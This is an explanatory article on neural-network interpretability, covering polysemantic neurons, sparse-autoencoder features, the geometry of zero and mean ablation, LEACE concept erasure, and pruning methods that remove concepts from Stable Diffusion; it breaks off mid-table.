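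Some of this is inevitable, because a language model starts from the same list of numbers every time it reads "bank", whatever the sense. As a control, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated R for these input lists. In GPT-2 it was 0.71, slightly below the 0.74 in the first layer, and the other models that predict the next token showed the same pattern. They concluded that the networks don't merely inherit the effect from their inputs, but the evidence for this is thin. In BERT and ELECTRA, two models of another type, R was lower in the first layer than in the input, and in GPT-2 it had fallen to 0.63 by the second layer. The networks seem mostly to reduce the influence of word form as they distinguish between the word's senses.

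The researchers also classified individual neurons. They called a neuron "sense-blind" if it was active for a word and its average activation differed between the two senses by less than half a standard deviation, and "sense-selective" if the difference was more than two standard deviations. In most of the models, fewer than 1 per cent of neurons were sense-selective. To check that this result didn't simply follow from the definitions, they also picked out neurons that responded reliably to one word and less to others, without using the sense labels. In GPT-2, 67 per cent of these neurons were sense-blind and 0.1 per cent were sense-selective.

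It is less clear how much word form has inflated earlier counts of polysemantic neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa found that about 57 per cent of input pairs that contained ambiguous words and activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word. But when they corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, only about 10 per cent of the GPT-2 neurons previously counted as polysemantic lost that status. They regard this as a lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 most word-specific neurons for each word, but it still leaves most of the apparent polysemanticity unexplained.

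Ait Hou and Hwa found a similar problem in sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of learned features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. But 18 to 36 per cent of the features active for ambiguous words failed to distinguish the two senses, depending on the model and layer, and a dictionary four times as large did no better. They interpret these features as tracking the form of the word, but this doesn't fit their most striking example well. That feature responds to 232 different ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and is active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. It can hardly identify a particular word and may instead serve a more general purpose, so the 18 to 36 per cent probably includes both word detectors and general-purpose features.

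An ablation experiment tested whether sense-selective neurons affect GPT-2's predictions. For each of 53 words, the researchers replaced the activations of selected neurons with their averages. Ablating neurons selective for the second sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by only 0.10 on sentences with the first. Ablating neurons selective for the first sense had a weaker effect, raising perplexity by 0.55 on first-sense sentences and lowering it by 0.10 on second-sense sentences. This result is hard to distinguish from chance, since ablating the same number of random neurons changed perplexity by −0.64 and −0.32. Ablating sense-blind neurons had little effect on either sense.

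### Branches of one generalisation

Ambiguous words can't explain the neuron for cats and cars. Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the AI company Goodfire, returned to that neuron in October 2026. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its best-known examples. On this view the neuron detects V shapes, which both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car can form. This explanation also fits a report in Hindustan Times, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

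Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and branches out into related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think the triggers were unrelated. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, quotes another case, in which a neuron responded mainly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to apparently random strings in web addresses. The strings turned out to be encoded text that contained words with "pr" when decoded.

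This account and superposition predict different things about small networks. If unrelated features share neurons because the network lacks space, a smaller network should have stranger mixtures. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser neurons instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. Changes to the architecture also made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original, even though the size and training data were the same. These results suggest that superposition was not the main reason the original was so hard to understand, but they don't show that unrelated concepts never share neurons in other networks.

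There is also some evidence of mixing in the original InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used sparse autoencoders to split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into features that were easier to interpret. But this doesn't settle whether a neuron's triggers were unrelated, since a sparse autoencoder could presumably also split a V-shape detector into features for pointed cats and pointed cars.

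For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts *neuron poles*, the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation, and estimates that about 90 per cent have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Counting poles gives a more favourable result than counting neurons would, because a neuron that responds positively to one concept and negatively to an unrelated one counts as two poles with one job each, even though pruning the neuron removes both.

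Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. In 2023 he and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, by their most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times, he now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. Since the model hasn't changed, the whole difference comes from better tools and different criteria.

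With a loose enough criterion, an observer could find a single meaning in any neuron. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay about Cammarata's work, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that all of them might come from Italy. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, similarly thought that Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic, according to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* in IBTimes UK. One way to guard against overly loose descriptions is to test whether they predict how the neuron responds to new inputs.

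### Predicting when a neuron fires

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, ran such tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each strong activation of a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

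AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The model was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because random text is seldom related to the described concept. The result is also weak evidence about rarer meanings. Suppose that half of the test passages activate a neuron, that its description covers nine-tenths of those, and that the judge makes no mistakes on random text. The accuracy would be 95 per cent even if the remaining tenth had nothing to do with the description.

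In a harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with the predicted ones. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The other 27 per cent could reflect other meanings or just imprecise predictions. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, though it doesn't rule out other triggers.

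All of these tests depend on the texts the researchers chose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asks for the same tests on nonsense text, on prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron could have one meaning in ordinary text and another in inputs like these.

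### Counting several concepts again

Other recent work still finds several concepts per neuron. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, argue that earlier automated methods hid polysemanticity by forcing each neuron into a single description. Their system collects the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and has a language model list every plausible explanation. It then splits these explanations into single conditions and groups those with similar meanings. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 groups, depending on the layer, while those in the smaller models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged between 2.2 and 2.5.

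The system then refines each group's description by checking how well it predicts the neuron's activations. After refinement, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.39 to 0.52 in Llama and 0.55 to 0.66 in the other two models. But the number of groups is fixed before refinement, so a group still counts as a concept even if its description predicts the activations poorly. Since the first step deliberately includes every plausible explanation, the method may count too many concepts. It also groups conditions by the meaning of their descriptions, so a neuron that detects "pr" in English, in encoded web addresses and in Bengali might count as having three concepts where Cammarata would see one.

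These counts are all based mainly on what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. Each neuron has a fixed column of W₂, so the input can change the strength and sign of its contribution but not the direction. The column could still combine unrelated concepts, but Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

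One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model produce the name "John", whether the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and the Bible if we judge it by its inputs, but its output has one obvious meaning.

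### One meaning, many uses

The neuron for "John" would still be a problem for pruning. If engineers deleted it to make the model forget password-cracking tools, they would also remove something that helps the model name the author of a Gospel. The model might still name him correctly, because Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But each deletion would weaken the model's recall of both facts, however clear the neuron's meaning was.

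The same is true of the V-shape neuron, which helps recognise both cats and cars whether or not one calls it polysemantic. But the chance of a remedy depends on whether the two concepts share a feature. If both depend on the same V-shape feature, they are like the English springer and the English setter, and engineers would have to leave the neuron alone and look for something used only to recognise cats.

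If Cammarata is right, collateral damage would be easier to predict, but not necessarily to avoid. Someone who knows that a neuron detects V shapes can check whether deleting it would affect the recognition of pool tables, but nobody would think to check wild boars before deleting a lipstick neuron. His experiments with networks of different sizes also suggest that larger networks may be easier to prune selectively, because a neuron that responds to only one kind of car might be deleted without affecting the other kinds, unlike one that responds to every kind.

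Some indirect evidence also suggests that language models use many neurons widely. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their prediction error within 2.9 per cent of its original level. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. Even in the largest model, then, the average neuron was kept on about a fifth of tokens, and few concepts that anyone would want to erase are relevant to that many. However, a minority of neurons that are almost always active could account for much of this average, and keeping a neuron doesn't prove that the model needed it. To find out which concepts depend on a particular neuron, researchers have to remove it and measure what gets worse.

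## What happens to other concepts when a shared neuron is removed?

When engineers zero a neuron, they erase one entry from the layer's list of activations. Every feature whose direction has a sizeable entry in that position then loses part of its signal. Some simple geometry shows how much. Suppose that the activations h are a sum of features, that each feature direction wᵢ has length 1, and that later layers read feature i by taking the dot product wᵢ·h. Removing a direction u, also of length 1, means subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

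h′ = h − (u·h)u

Zeroing neuron 1 is the case u = (1, 0, …, 0). The removal multiplies the strength of feature i by

1 − (u·wᵢ)²

and changes its overlap with feature j from wᵢ·wⱼ to

wᵢ·wⱼ − (u·wᵢ)(u·wⱼ)

Removing a shared neuron can harm other concepts by weakening their signals and by changing the interference between them. If wᵢ is the vector that represents concept i, and u is the unit vector along the removed neuron's direction, then wᵢ loses (u·wᵢ)² of its squared length.

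### Two features on two neurons

Suppose two features are orthogonal but lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Zeroing the first neuron leaves only the second, whose activation is 0.71(f₁ + f₂). Reading either feature now gives the same result:

½f₁ + ½f₂

Each feature has lost half its strength and now includes half of the other. If feature 1 stands for golf balls and feature 2 for trombones, this layer's output to later layers no longer indicates which of the two the picture should contain. Zeroing the second neuron instead does similar damage, and zeroing both neurons removes both features.

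Removing the direction u = (0.71, 0.71) works much better than removing a neuron. Only f₂w₂ remains, so the golf ball is gone and the trombone is as strong as before. Pruning put the trombone at risk only because it deleted along the neuron axes instead of the golf ball's direction. Engineers could make the removal permanent by replacing the outgoing weights W₂ with W₂(I − uuᵀ), where I is the identity matrix.

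### Three features on two neurons

If the layer stores three features 120 degrees apart, with directions (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), zeroing neuron 1 removes the first feature completely. The other two each lose a quarter of their squared length and end up pointing in exactly opposite directions, and their dot product goes from −½ to −¾.

How much this matters depends on the input. If feature 2 is present alone at strength 1, its reading falls from 1 to ¾. If features 2 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their readings fall from ½, already reduced by interference, to zero, because the two features now cancel. Removing feature 1 can also help. When features 1 and 2 are present together, the reading of feature 2 rises from ½ to ¾ because feature 1 no longer interferes with it.

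Neuron 1 already lies along the target feature's direction, so a different choice of axes wouldn't help. No other linear edit that removes the target would fully protect the remaining features, because the three directions add up to zero. Any linear map that sends the first to zero must therefore send the other two to opposite points. Engineers could restore the lost strength by scaling up the remaining activations, but features 2 and 3 would still cancel whenever they occurred together with equal strength.

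### Ten thousand features on a thousand neurons

The losses in both examples follow the same rule. With two features in two dimensions, zeroing a neuron costs ½ + ½ = 1 in squared length, and removing a feature direction costs 1 + 0 = 1. With three features in two dimensions, the cost is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1½. In general, if n features of length 1 lie evenly in m dimensions, removing any one direction costs

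Σᵢ (u·wᵢ)² = n/m

"Evenly" here means that WWᵀ = (n/m)I, where the columns of W are the feature directions. Mathematicians call this arrangement a tight frame, and *A brief introduction to Hilbert space frame theory and its applications* (Casazza and Lynch, 2015) covers the theory. Even when the arrangement is uneven, the damage from zeroing each of the m neurons separately adds up to n, the total squared length of all the features, so the average per neuron is n/m. Unevenness only makes removing some neurons less damaging than removing others.

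With 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons, each removal costs 10. What matters is how much of this falls on the target:

| What the engineers remove | Loss to the target | Average loss to each other feature | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own direction | 1 | 0.0009 | 10 |
| One neuron, if the target uses all 1,000 equally | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 900 neurons, if the target uses all 1,000 equally | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9,000 |
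| 50 neurons, if the target uses only those 50 | 1 | 0.05 | 500 |

Removing the target concept's direction removes all of the target and, on average, less than a thousandth of the other features' squared length. Zeroing one neuron does about the same damage to the other features but barely affects the target. To remove a concept spread across many neurons, engineers have to prune many of them, and the damage adds up. Even when a concept uses only 50 neurons, pruning them removes an average of 5 per cent of the other features' squared length, about 55 times as much as removing the concept's direction.

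When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned language models, performance fell far more on code than on general text. Pruning could not be this selective if every feature used all the neurons equally, so real networks do not spread features that evenly.

### The smallest possible overlap

The figure of 0.0009 is the lowest average that any arrangement of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions can achieve. It comes from the *Welch bound*, named after L. R. Welch, who published it in 1974. Dividing the minimum total of squared overlaps, n(n − m)/m, by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives

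average (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The largest overlap must be at least the square root of this bound, or 0.03 in the example. Three features at 120 degrees to each other meet the bound exactly, with a squared overlap of ¼ for each pair.

As the number of features n grows, the bound approaches 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. Putting ten times as many features in the same 1,000 dimensions would raise the average loss per feature only from 0.0009 to 0.00099, but the loss would affect ten times as many features. With the original number of features, doubling the dimensions to 2,000 would lower the average loss to 0.0004.

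Random directions come very close to the bound without any special arrangement. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared them with 40 sets of directions from trained systems, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the output weights of feed-forward layers. With the best possible linear readout, the remaining interference was at most 0.05 per cent above the bound for random directions and 0.6 to 20 per cent above it for the trained ones. Sparse autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights stayed within 0.7 per cent of the bound, so most of the excess seems to come from what the real models had learned.

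A concept can lose much more than the average. If the directions for "English springer" and "English setter" had a dot product of 0.6, removing the springer direction would reduce the setter direction's squared length by 36%, which is 400 times the average loss in the example.

### Zero or the average?

Pruning sets a neuron to zero, but zero has no special meaning for many neurons. Researchers who switch off parts of a network to study them often use *mean ablation* instead, which replaces the activation with its average over some set of inputs. The expected squared change in the activation is

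zero ablation: variance + average²

mean ablation: variance

For a neuron with an average activation of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared change in activation is 26 under zero ablation, which sets the activation to 0, and 1 under mean ablation, which sets it to its average. Most of the change from zeroing comes from losing the constant 5, which later layers have used like a bias. For a neuron with an activation of 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest, the two values are 0.01 and 0.0099. The choice between zero and mean ablation therefore matters most for neurons that are nearly always active, such as general-purpose neurons.

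Engineers could also make mean ablation permanent. Before deleting the neuron, they would multiply its column of W₂ by its average activation and add the result to the constants b₂. The choice of inputs for the average matters because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean ablation deletes information that varies across those inputs and preserves what is constant. An average over pictures of golf balls would preserve the information that a golf ball is present, so the retain set is a better choice.

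Setting a neuron to zero can also create a false signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones. The neutral value would be 4, so zero is further towards "false" than the activation for any false statement. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe this with a scale on which +1 is the original signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the opposite signal. On this scale, zeroing the neuron on a true statement gives −2.

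Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". To separate the two, they searched for the least harmful constant replacement for a component's output. They tested attention heads and whole feed-forward layers of a small GPT-2 model on completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much harm as zero and 33 per cent as much as the component's average output. Most of the harm from zeroing therefore came from inserting a bad value, at least for these large components on this narrow task.

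A comparison between components can still give the same answer whether their activations are replaced with zeros or with averages. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated the parts of language models that mattered for six different tasks and measured the damage to performance on each task. Their conclusions from zero ablation held when they repeated the experiments with averages.

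A neuron's average activation may be a value that never occurs, as when the activation is always either 0 or 10. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) therefore describes copying the activation from another, randomly chosen input as probably the most principled method. This is useful in experiments but not for pruning, because the network would need a new value every time it ran.

### The least disturbing linear removal

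Engineers can do better than removing a single direction in the ordinary way if they may use any linear edit. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula for the edit that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. The formula relies on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activations with and without the concept are the same.

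Let Δ be the difference between these two averages. Any linear edit that sends Δ to zero erases the concept in this sense, and the one with the smallest average squared change is

h′ = h − Δ · [ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ]

Here μ is the average of all activations and Σ is their covariance, a table of how the entries vary together. The fraction estimates how much of the concept is present, and the formula subtracts that amount of Δ. The factor Σ⁻¹ improves the estimate by correcting for variation from other features. Without it, the formula would perform the ordinary removal of the direction Δ.

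Suppose two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) vary independently and by equal amounts. Removing the direction (1, 0) also removes 0.36 of the second feature's squared length. LEACE instead estimates the first feature's value as h₁ − 0.75h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the coordinates of the activation, and subtracts only that feature's contribution. The estimate is exact here, so the second feature stays intact even though the directions overlap.

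This works because there are no more features than dimensions. With three features 120 degrees apart that vary independently and equally, Σ is the same in every direction, so the correction has no effect. LEACE then sets neuron 1 to its average, with the same loss of a quarter for each of the other features. In the example with 10,000 evenly spaced features, LEACE is likewise equivalent to removing the target's direction.

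LEACE did much less damage than older methods when researchers erased information about parts of speech from language models. In one layer of BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while an older method removed 360 and still left some of the information behind. When the researchers erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with a similar method that doesn't correct for correlations. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. Since LEACE and the other method hide the same information from linear classifiers, the difference between their errors is probably collateral damage. The rise to 1.73 is harder to interpret, because a model that can't use parts of speech should predict text less well even without collateral damage.

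The smallest change to the activations isn't necessarily the least harmful, since some features matter more than others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses a variant called SPLINCE, which also preserves the linear relationship between the activations and a task that the engineers want to protect. Both methods give guarantees only against linear classifiers. If the activations had the same average with and without a golf ball but were more spread out when one was present, a non-linear classifier could still detect the ball.

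### What the linear picture leaves out

Real networks have non-linear functions between their layers, so weakening a feature may not weaken the output proportionally. If a later neuron responds only when its input exceeds 0.9, reducing that input from 1 to 0.95 doesn't stop the response, but reducing it to 0.85 does. Many small losses could therefore go unnoticed until further pruning pushed an input below its threshold. The two small examples also use negative activations, which a hidden neuron with a ReLU can't have, so they describe a layer's output y better than its hidden neurons.

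Later layers can also reduce the damage. When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts often seem to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation is present before the ablation. In four language models that judged whether statements were true, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later neurons and directions that these could influence, 52 opposed their signal in proportion to its strength. If a signal adds 10 to the output and this opposition subtracts 3, deleting the signal also removes the opposition, so the output falls by only 7. The proportion may not be typical, because the researchers chose candidates linked to words for truth and falsehood. But *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that later layers correct earlier ones on nearly all tokens, even without ablation. Such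 correction could protect the concepts engineers want to keep, but it could also preserve some of the concept they want to remove.

Finally, squared length counts every feature equally, although a small loss matters more for a feature that appears in half of all pictures than for one that appears in a few. Networks also don't space their features evenly. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features in a pentagon more frequent, the others moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, until the network stopped representing it. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) similarly found that frequent features in a toy model overlapped less with others than rare ones did. Erasing a rare concept, such as one painter's style, may therefore do more damage than the even-spacing estimate suggests, and much of that damage may fall on other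 rare concepts, where tests on everyday captions could easily miss it.

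## How much quality is lost when concepts are pruned from image generators?

The geometry suggests that deleting a small part of a network does little harm, and that the harm adds up as engineers delete more. Tests on Stable Diffusion broadly support this. Pruning the concept of nudity barely changes the standard quality scores, while pruning ten kinds of object lowers them substantially. More than half of that loss comes from weights that seem to serve only one, two or three of the ten kinds.

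The most detailed results come from two methods, ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All. Both prune single weights in W₂, the outgoing weights of a feed-forward layer.

### How ConceptPrune selects weights

To remove Van Gogh's style, Chavhan and colleagues use pairs of prompts such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat". They run the generator on both, starting from the same noise, and score every weight with a formula from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models:

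S[i,j] = |W₂[i,j]| · ‖Hⱼ‖

W₂[i,j] is the weight that connects hidden neuron j to output i. Hⱼ lists the neuron's activations across all prompts and image positions, and ‖Hⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A weight scores highly if it is large and its neuron is strongly active. Wanda prunes the weights with the lowest scores because removing them harms the model least. ConceptPrune instead prunes weights with high scores.

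At each denoising step, a weight becomes a candidate if its score on the Van Gogh prompts is in the top k per cent for its output and higher than its score on the plain prompts. The comparison is meant to exclude weights that help draw any cat, which the ranking alone would include. The method prunes every weight that was a candidate in any of the first 10 of the 50 steps. Chavhan and colleagues set k to 2 for styles and objects. Using fewer than 10 steps missed part of the concept, and using more made the pictures visibly worse.

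A weight passes the comparison if neuron j was even slightly more active with Van Gogh than without, because |W₂[i,j]| is the same for both sets of prompts and cancels out. For example, one weight might score 50 without the concept and 50.5 with it, while another scores 2 and 20. Both pass, and the first ranks higher, although its neuron is almost equally active in both sets of pictures. ConceptPrune can therefore remove the weights of general-purpose neurons that happen to be slightly more active for the target.

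### Removing one concept at a time

When Chavhan and colleagues used pruning to remove five painters' styles, one at a time, the average CLIP score on prompts naming the painter fell from 42.1 to 26.9, the lowest score among the nine methods they compared. On everyday captions from COCO, the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 29.9 and FID rose from 14.5 to 16.9. Selective Amnesia, which fine-tunes the whole denoiser, removed the styles almost as well, scoring 27.1, but its COCO CLIP score stayed at 31.3 and its FID was 14.7. By these measures, a generator can lose a painter's style with hardly any other damage, so most of the quality lost to pruning was avoidable.

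The effect on other painters' styles is less clear. After Chavhan and colleagues pruned Van Gogh, prompts naming Monet, Dalí, Picasso or Leonardo scored 30.2 on average, about the same as after UCE, a method that rewrites attention weights with a formula. They describe the damage to similar styles as minimal, but the unedited average for all five painters, including Van Gogh, was 42.1. They don't give an unedited score for each painter, but if the two sets of scores are comparable, both methods badly damaged styles they were supposed to preserve. Dalí's score was 31.2 after they pruned Van Gogh, only slightly higher than the 29.8 after they pruned Dalí himself.

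The results for objects look better. Chavhan and colleagues removed one class at a time from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. The classifier recognised the removed object in 1.7 per cent of pictures and the other nine in 85.9 per cent. Deng and colleagues measured an average of about 90 per cent across the ten classes in an unedited model, so removing one object seems to lower the recognition rate for the others by four or five points. The exact figures depend on the set-up. In the first version of their paper, Chavhan and colleagues reported 80.4 per cent for the other nine objects, and some individual results differed from the final ones by almost 14 points.

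Imagenette can also miss damage to related concepts, which is the most likely kind. It contains one breed of dog, one fish and one musical instrument, so a generator could lose every other breed along with the English springer and still have perfect preserving accuracy. The few related breeds that Chavhan and colleagues lost therefore don't show up in these figures.

Nudity was easier to remove. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, the number that produced nudity fell from 796 to 47.

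### Are a concept's weights separate from the rest?

Chavhan and colleagues say that the weights they prune are separate from those used to draw objects in general. To test this, they reversed the comparison and pruned weights that ranked highly but scored lower with Van Gogh than without. In their example pictures, this removed the object and kept the style, whereas pruning the Van Gogh weights did the opposite.

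The pictures suggest that the generator uses partly different weights to draw a cat and to paint it like Van Gogh, but they don't show that the Van Gogh weights have no other use. No weight can score both higher and lower with Van Gogh at the same step, so the definition keeps the two sets separate at each step, however the network works. The prompts also covered only 20 everyday objects, with and without Van Gogh. If a weight also produced another painter's swirling brushstrokes, it would still count as a Van Gogh weight in this comparison.

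In an experiment on gender, they pruned the weights that responded more to prompts such as "a man" than to prompts such as "a woman", or the reverse, and then requested pictures of people in 35 professions. The person's gender changed in 87 per cent of cases on average. But sometimes the person disappeared from the picture, especially in professions with strong gender stereotypes, such as carpenter and secretary. Evidently, some of the weights that distinguish men from women also help the generator draw people in general.

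### How Forget-It-All selects weights

Deng and colleagues designed Forget-It-All to remove many concepts at once. For each weight, they multiply the Wanda score by a third factor:

U[i,j] = |W₂[i,j]| · ‖Hⱼ‖ · |cos(Hⱼ, Yᵢ)|

Yᵢ lists the values of output i at the same positions as the activations in Hⱼ. The cosine is close to 1 if the neuron's activations follow the same pattern as the output and close to 0 if the patterns have little in common. A weight therefore scores low if its neuron is active but contributes little to the output's pattern.

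They calculate U for several pictures with the concept and several without it, and take the difference:

S[i,j] = max(0, μ_c − μ_b − σ_b)

Here μ_c is the average with the concept, μ_b is the average without it, and σ_b is the standard deviation without it. This excludes weights whose scores barely change. If σ_b is 1, a weight that averages 50 without the concept and 50.5 with it now scores 0, and one that averages 2 without it and 20 with it scores 17.

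The method then combines each weight's scores across the denoising steps. Half of the combined score is the weight's average score, and the other half is the share of steps in which the weight ranks near the top of its layer, typically in the top 5 per cent. ConceptPrune can remove a weight because of a single step, but this method removes only weights that respond strongly or repeatedly.

Finally, a weight is flagged for a concept if it ranks near the top both among the weights leading to its output and in its layer as a whole. Deng and colleagues set the cut-off at the top 0.7 per cent for seven of the Imagenette objects and the top 3 per cent for golf balls, parachutes and gas pumps, which are harder to forget and need more pruning.

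### Sparing the weights that many targets share

Forget-It-All doesn't prune every weight flagged for at least one target, because it leaves the "concept-agnostic" weights in place. If there are C targets, the method spares a weight flagged for at least

τ = ⌈αC⌉

of them, where α is a fraction set by the engineers and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the targets are golf balls, parachutes, churches, gas pumps and tench (a kind of fish), and α is 0.6. Then τ is 3, and four weights might fare as follows:

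| Weight | Flagged for | Number of flags | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | golf balls | 1 | pruned |
| B | golf balls, parachutes | 2 | pruned |
| C | golf balls, parachutes, churches | 3 | spared |
| D | none | 0 | never a candidate |

Deng and colleagues tested the rule by removing all ten Imagenette objects from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They flagged 207,571 weights and tried several values of α:

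| Weights spared | Number spared | CLIP score on COCO | Accuracy on forgotten objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.32 | 1.6% |
| Flagged for 8 or more objects (α = 0.8) | 127 | 29.12 | 1.7% |
| Flagged for 6 or more (α = 0.6) | 1,348 | 29.46 | 1.9% |
| Flagged for 4 or more (α = 0.4) | 6,014 | 29.78 | 5.2% |
| Unedited model | – | 31.42 | 90.3% |

Pruning every flagged weight lowered the CLIP score by 3.1 points. Sparing only 1,348 of them, or about one in 150, recovered 1.14 points, more than a third of the loss, and the objects remained almost completely forgotten. Most of the benefit came from the 127 most widely flagged weights, which recovered 0.8 points. The next 1,221 recovered another 0.34, and the 4,666 after those recovered 0.32. A very small set of weights seems to contribute to almost every picture, and a simple count seems to be enough to find some of them.

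Some of this benefit might have another cause, since weights flagged for eight different objects are probably also unusually large or connected to unusually active neurons. Deng and colleagues could check this by sparing 127 other flagged weights that are similar in size and connected to similarly active neurons.

Of the weights flagged for the ten objects, almost four-fifths (165,009) were flagged for a single object, and only 6,014 for four or more. When Deng and colleagues spared every weight flagged for four or more objects, the CLIP score was still 1.64 points below that of the unedited model. Pruning only weights flagged for three objects or fewer was therefore enough to cause over half of the total loss. Few COCO pictures show cassette players or French horns, so pruning weights flagged for one object should hardly affect the score if those weights are specific to that object.

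ConceptPrune did worse on the same test, leaving 7.3 per cent of the objects recognisable, with a CLIP score of 27.93. Forget-It-All without the sparing rule left 1.6 per cent recognisable and scored 28.32. A better way of choosing what to prune therefore improved forgetting and recovered a little quality, but sparing the shared weights recovered considerably more. Chavhan and colleagues had reported a score of 29.9 for removing several objects with ConceptPrune, about two points higher than Deng and colleagues measured, perhaps because the settings or the number of objects differed.

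The fine-tuning methods mostly preserved more quality but erased much less. MACE, for example, scored 31.05 but left 78 per cent of the objects recognisable.

### Why the outgoing weights?

Both research groups found that W₂ was the best place to prune. When Deng and colleagues instead pruned W₁, the incoming weights of the same neurons, the model forgot less (7.0 per cent of the objects were still recognisable) and was damaged more (its CLIP score was 27.82). This may be because changing a weight in W₁ changes a hidden neuron's activation and therefore every output the neuron contributes to, whereas changing a weight in W₂ directly affects only one output.

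Pruning attention layers was less effective at removing objects and still did some damage. After Deng and colleagues pruned the weights that carry content from the prompt into the image, the generator still drew 73 per cent of the targeted objects recognisably, and its CLIP score fell by 0.6 points.

How the two rankings are combined also matters, though less. Ranking weights only within each output left 2.4 per cent of the objects recognisable and gave a CLIP score of 29.67. Ranking them only within each layer gave 2.8 per cent and 29.82. Requiring both, as Forget-It-All does, gave 1.9 per cent and 29.46. Combining the rankings therefore improves forgetting slightly but also slightly lowers image quality, and these figures don't show that it is more selective.

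### What happens to the objects that should stay

In another test, Deng and colleagues removed only five Imagenette objects (garbage trucks, cassette players, tench, English springers and chain saws) and tested the other five. Both methods forgot the targets well, with accuracies of 2.7 per cent for ConceptPrune and 2.1 per cent for Forget-It-All. They differed much more on the objects to keep:

| Object to keep | Unedited | ConceptPrune | Forget-It-All |
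|---|---|---|---|
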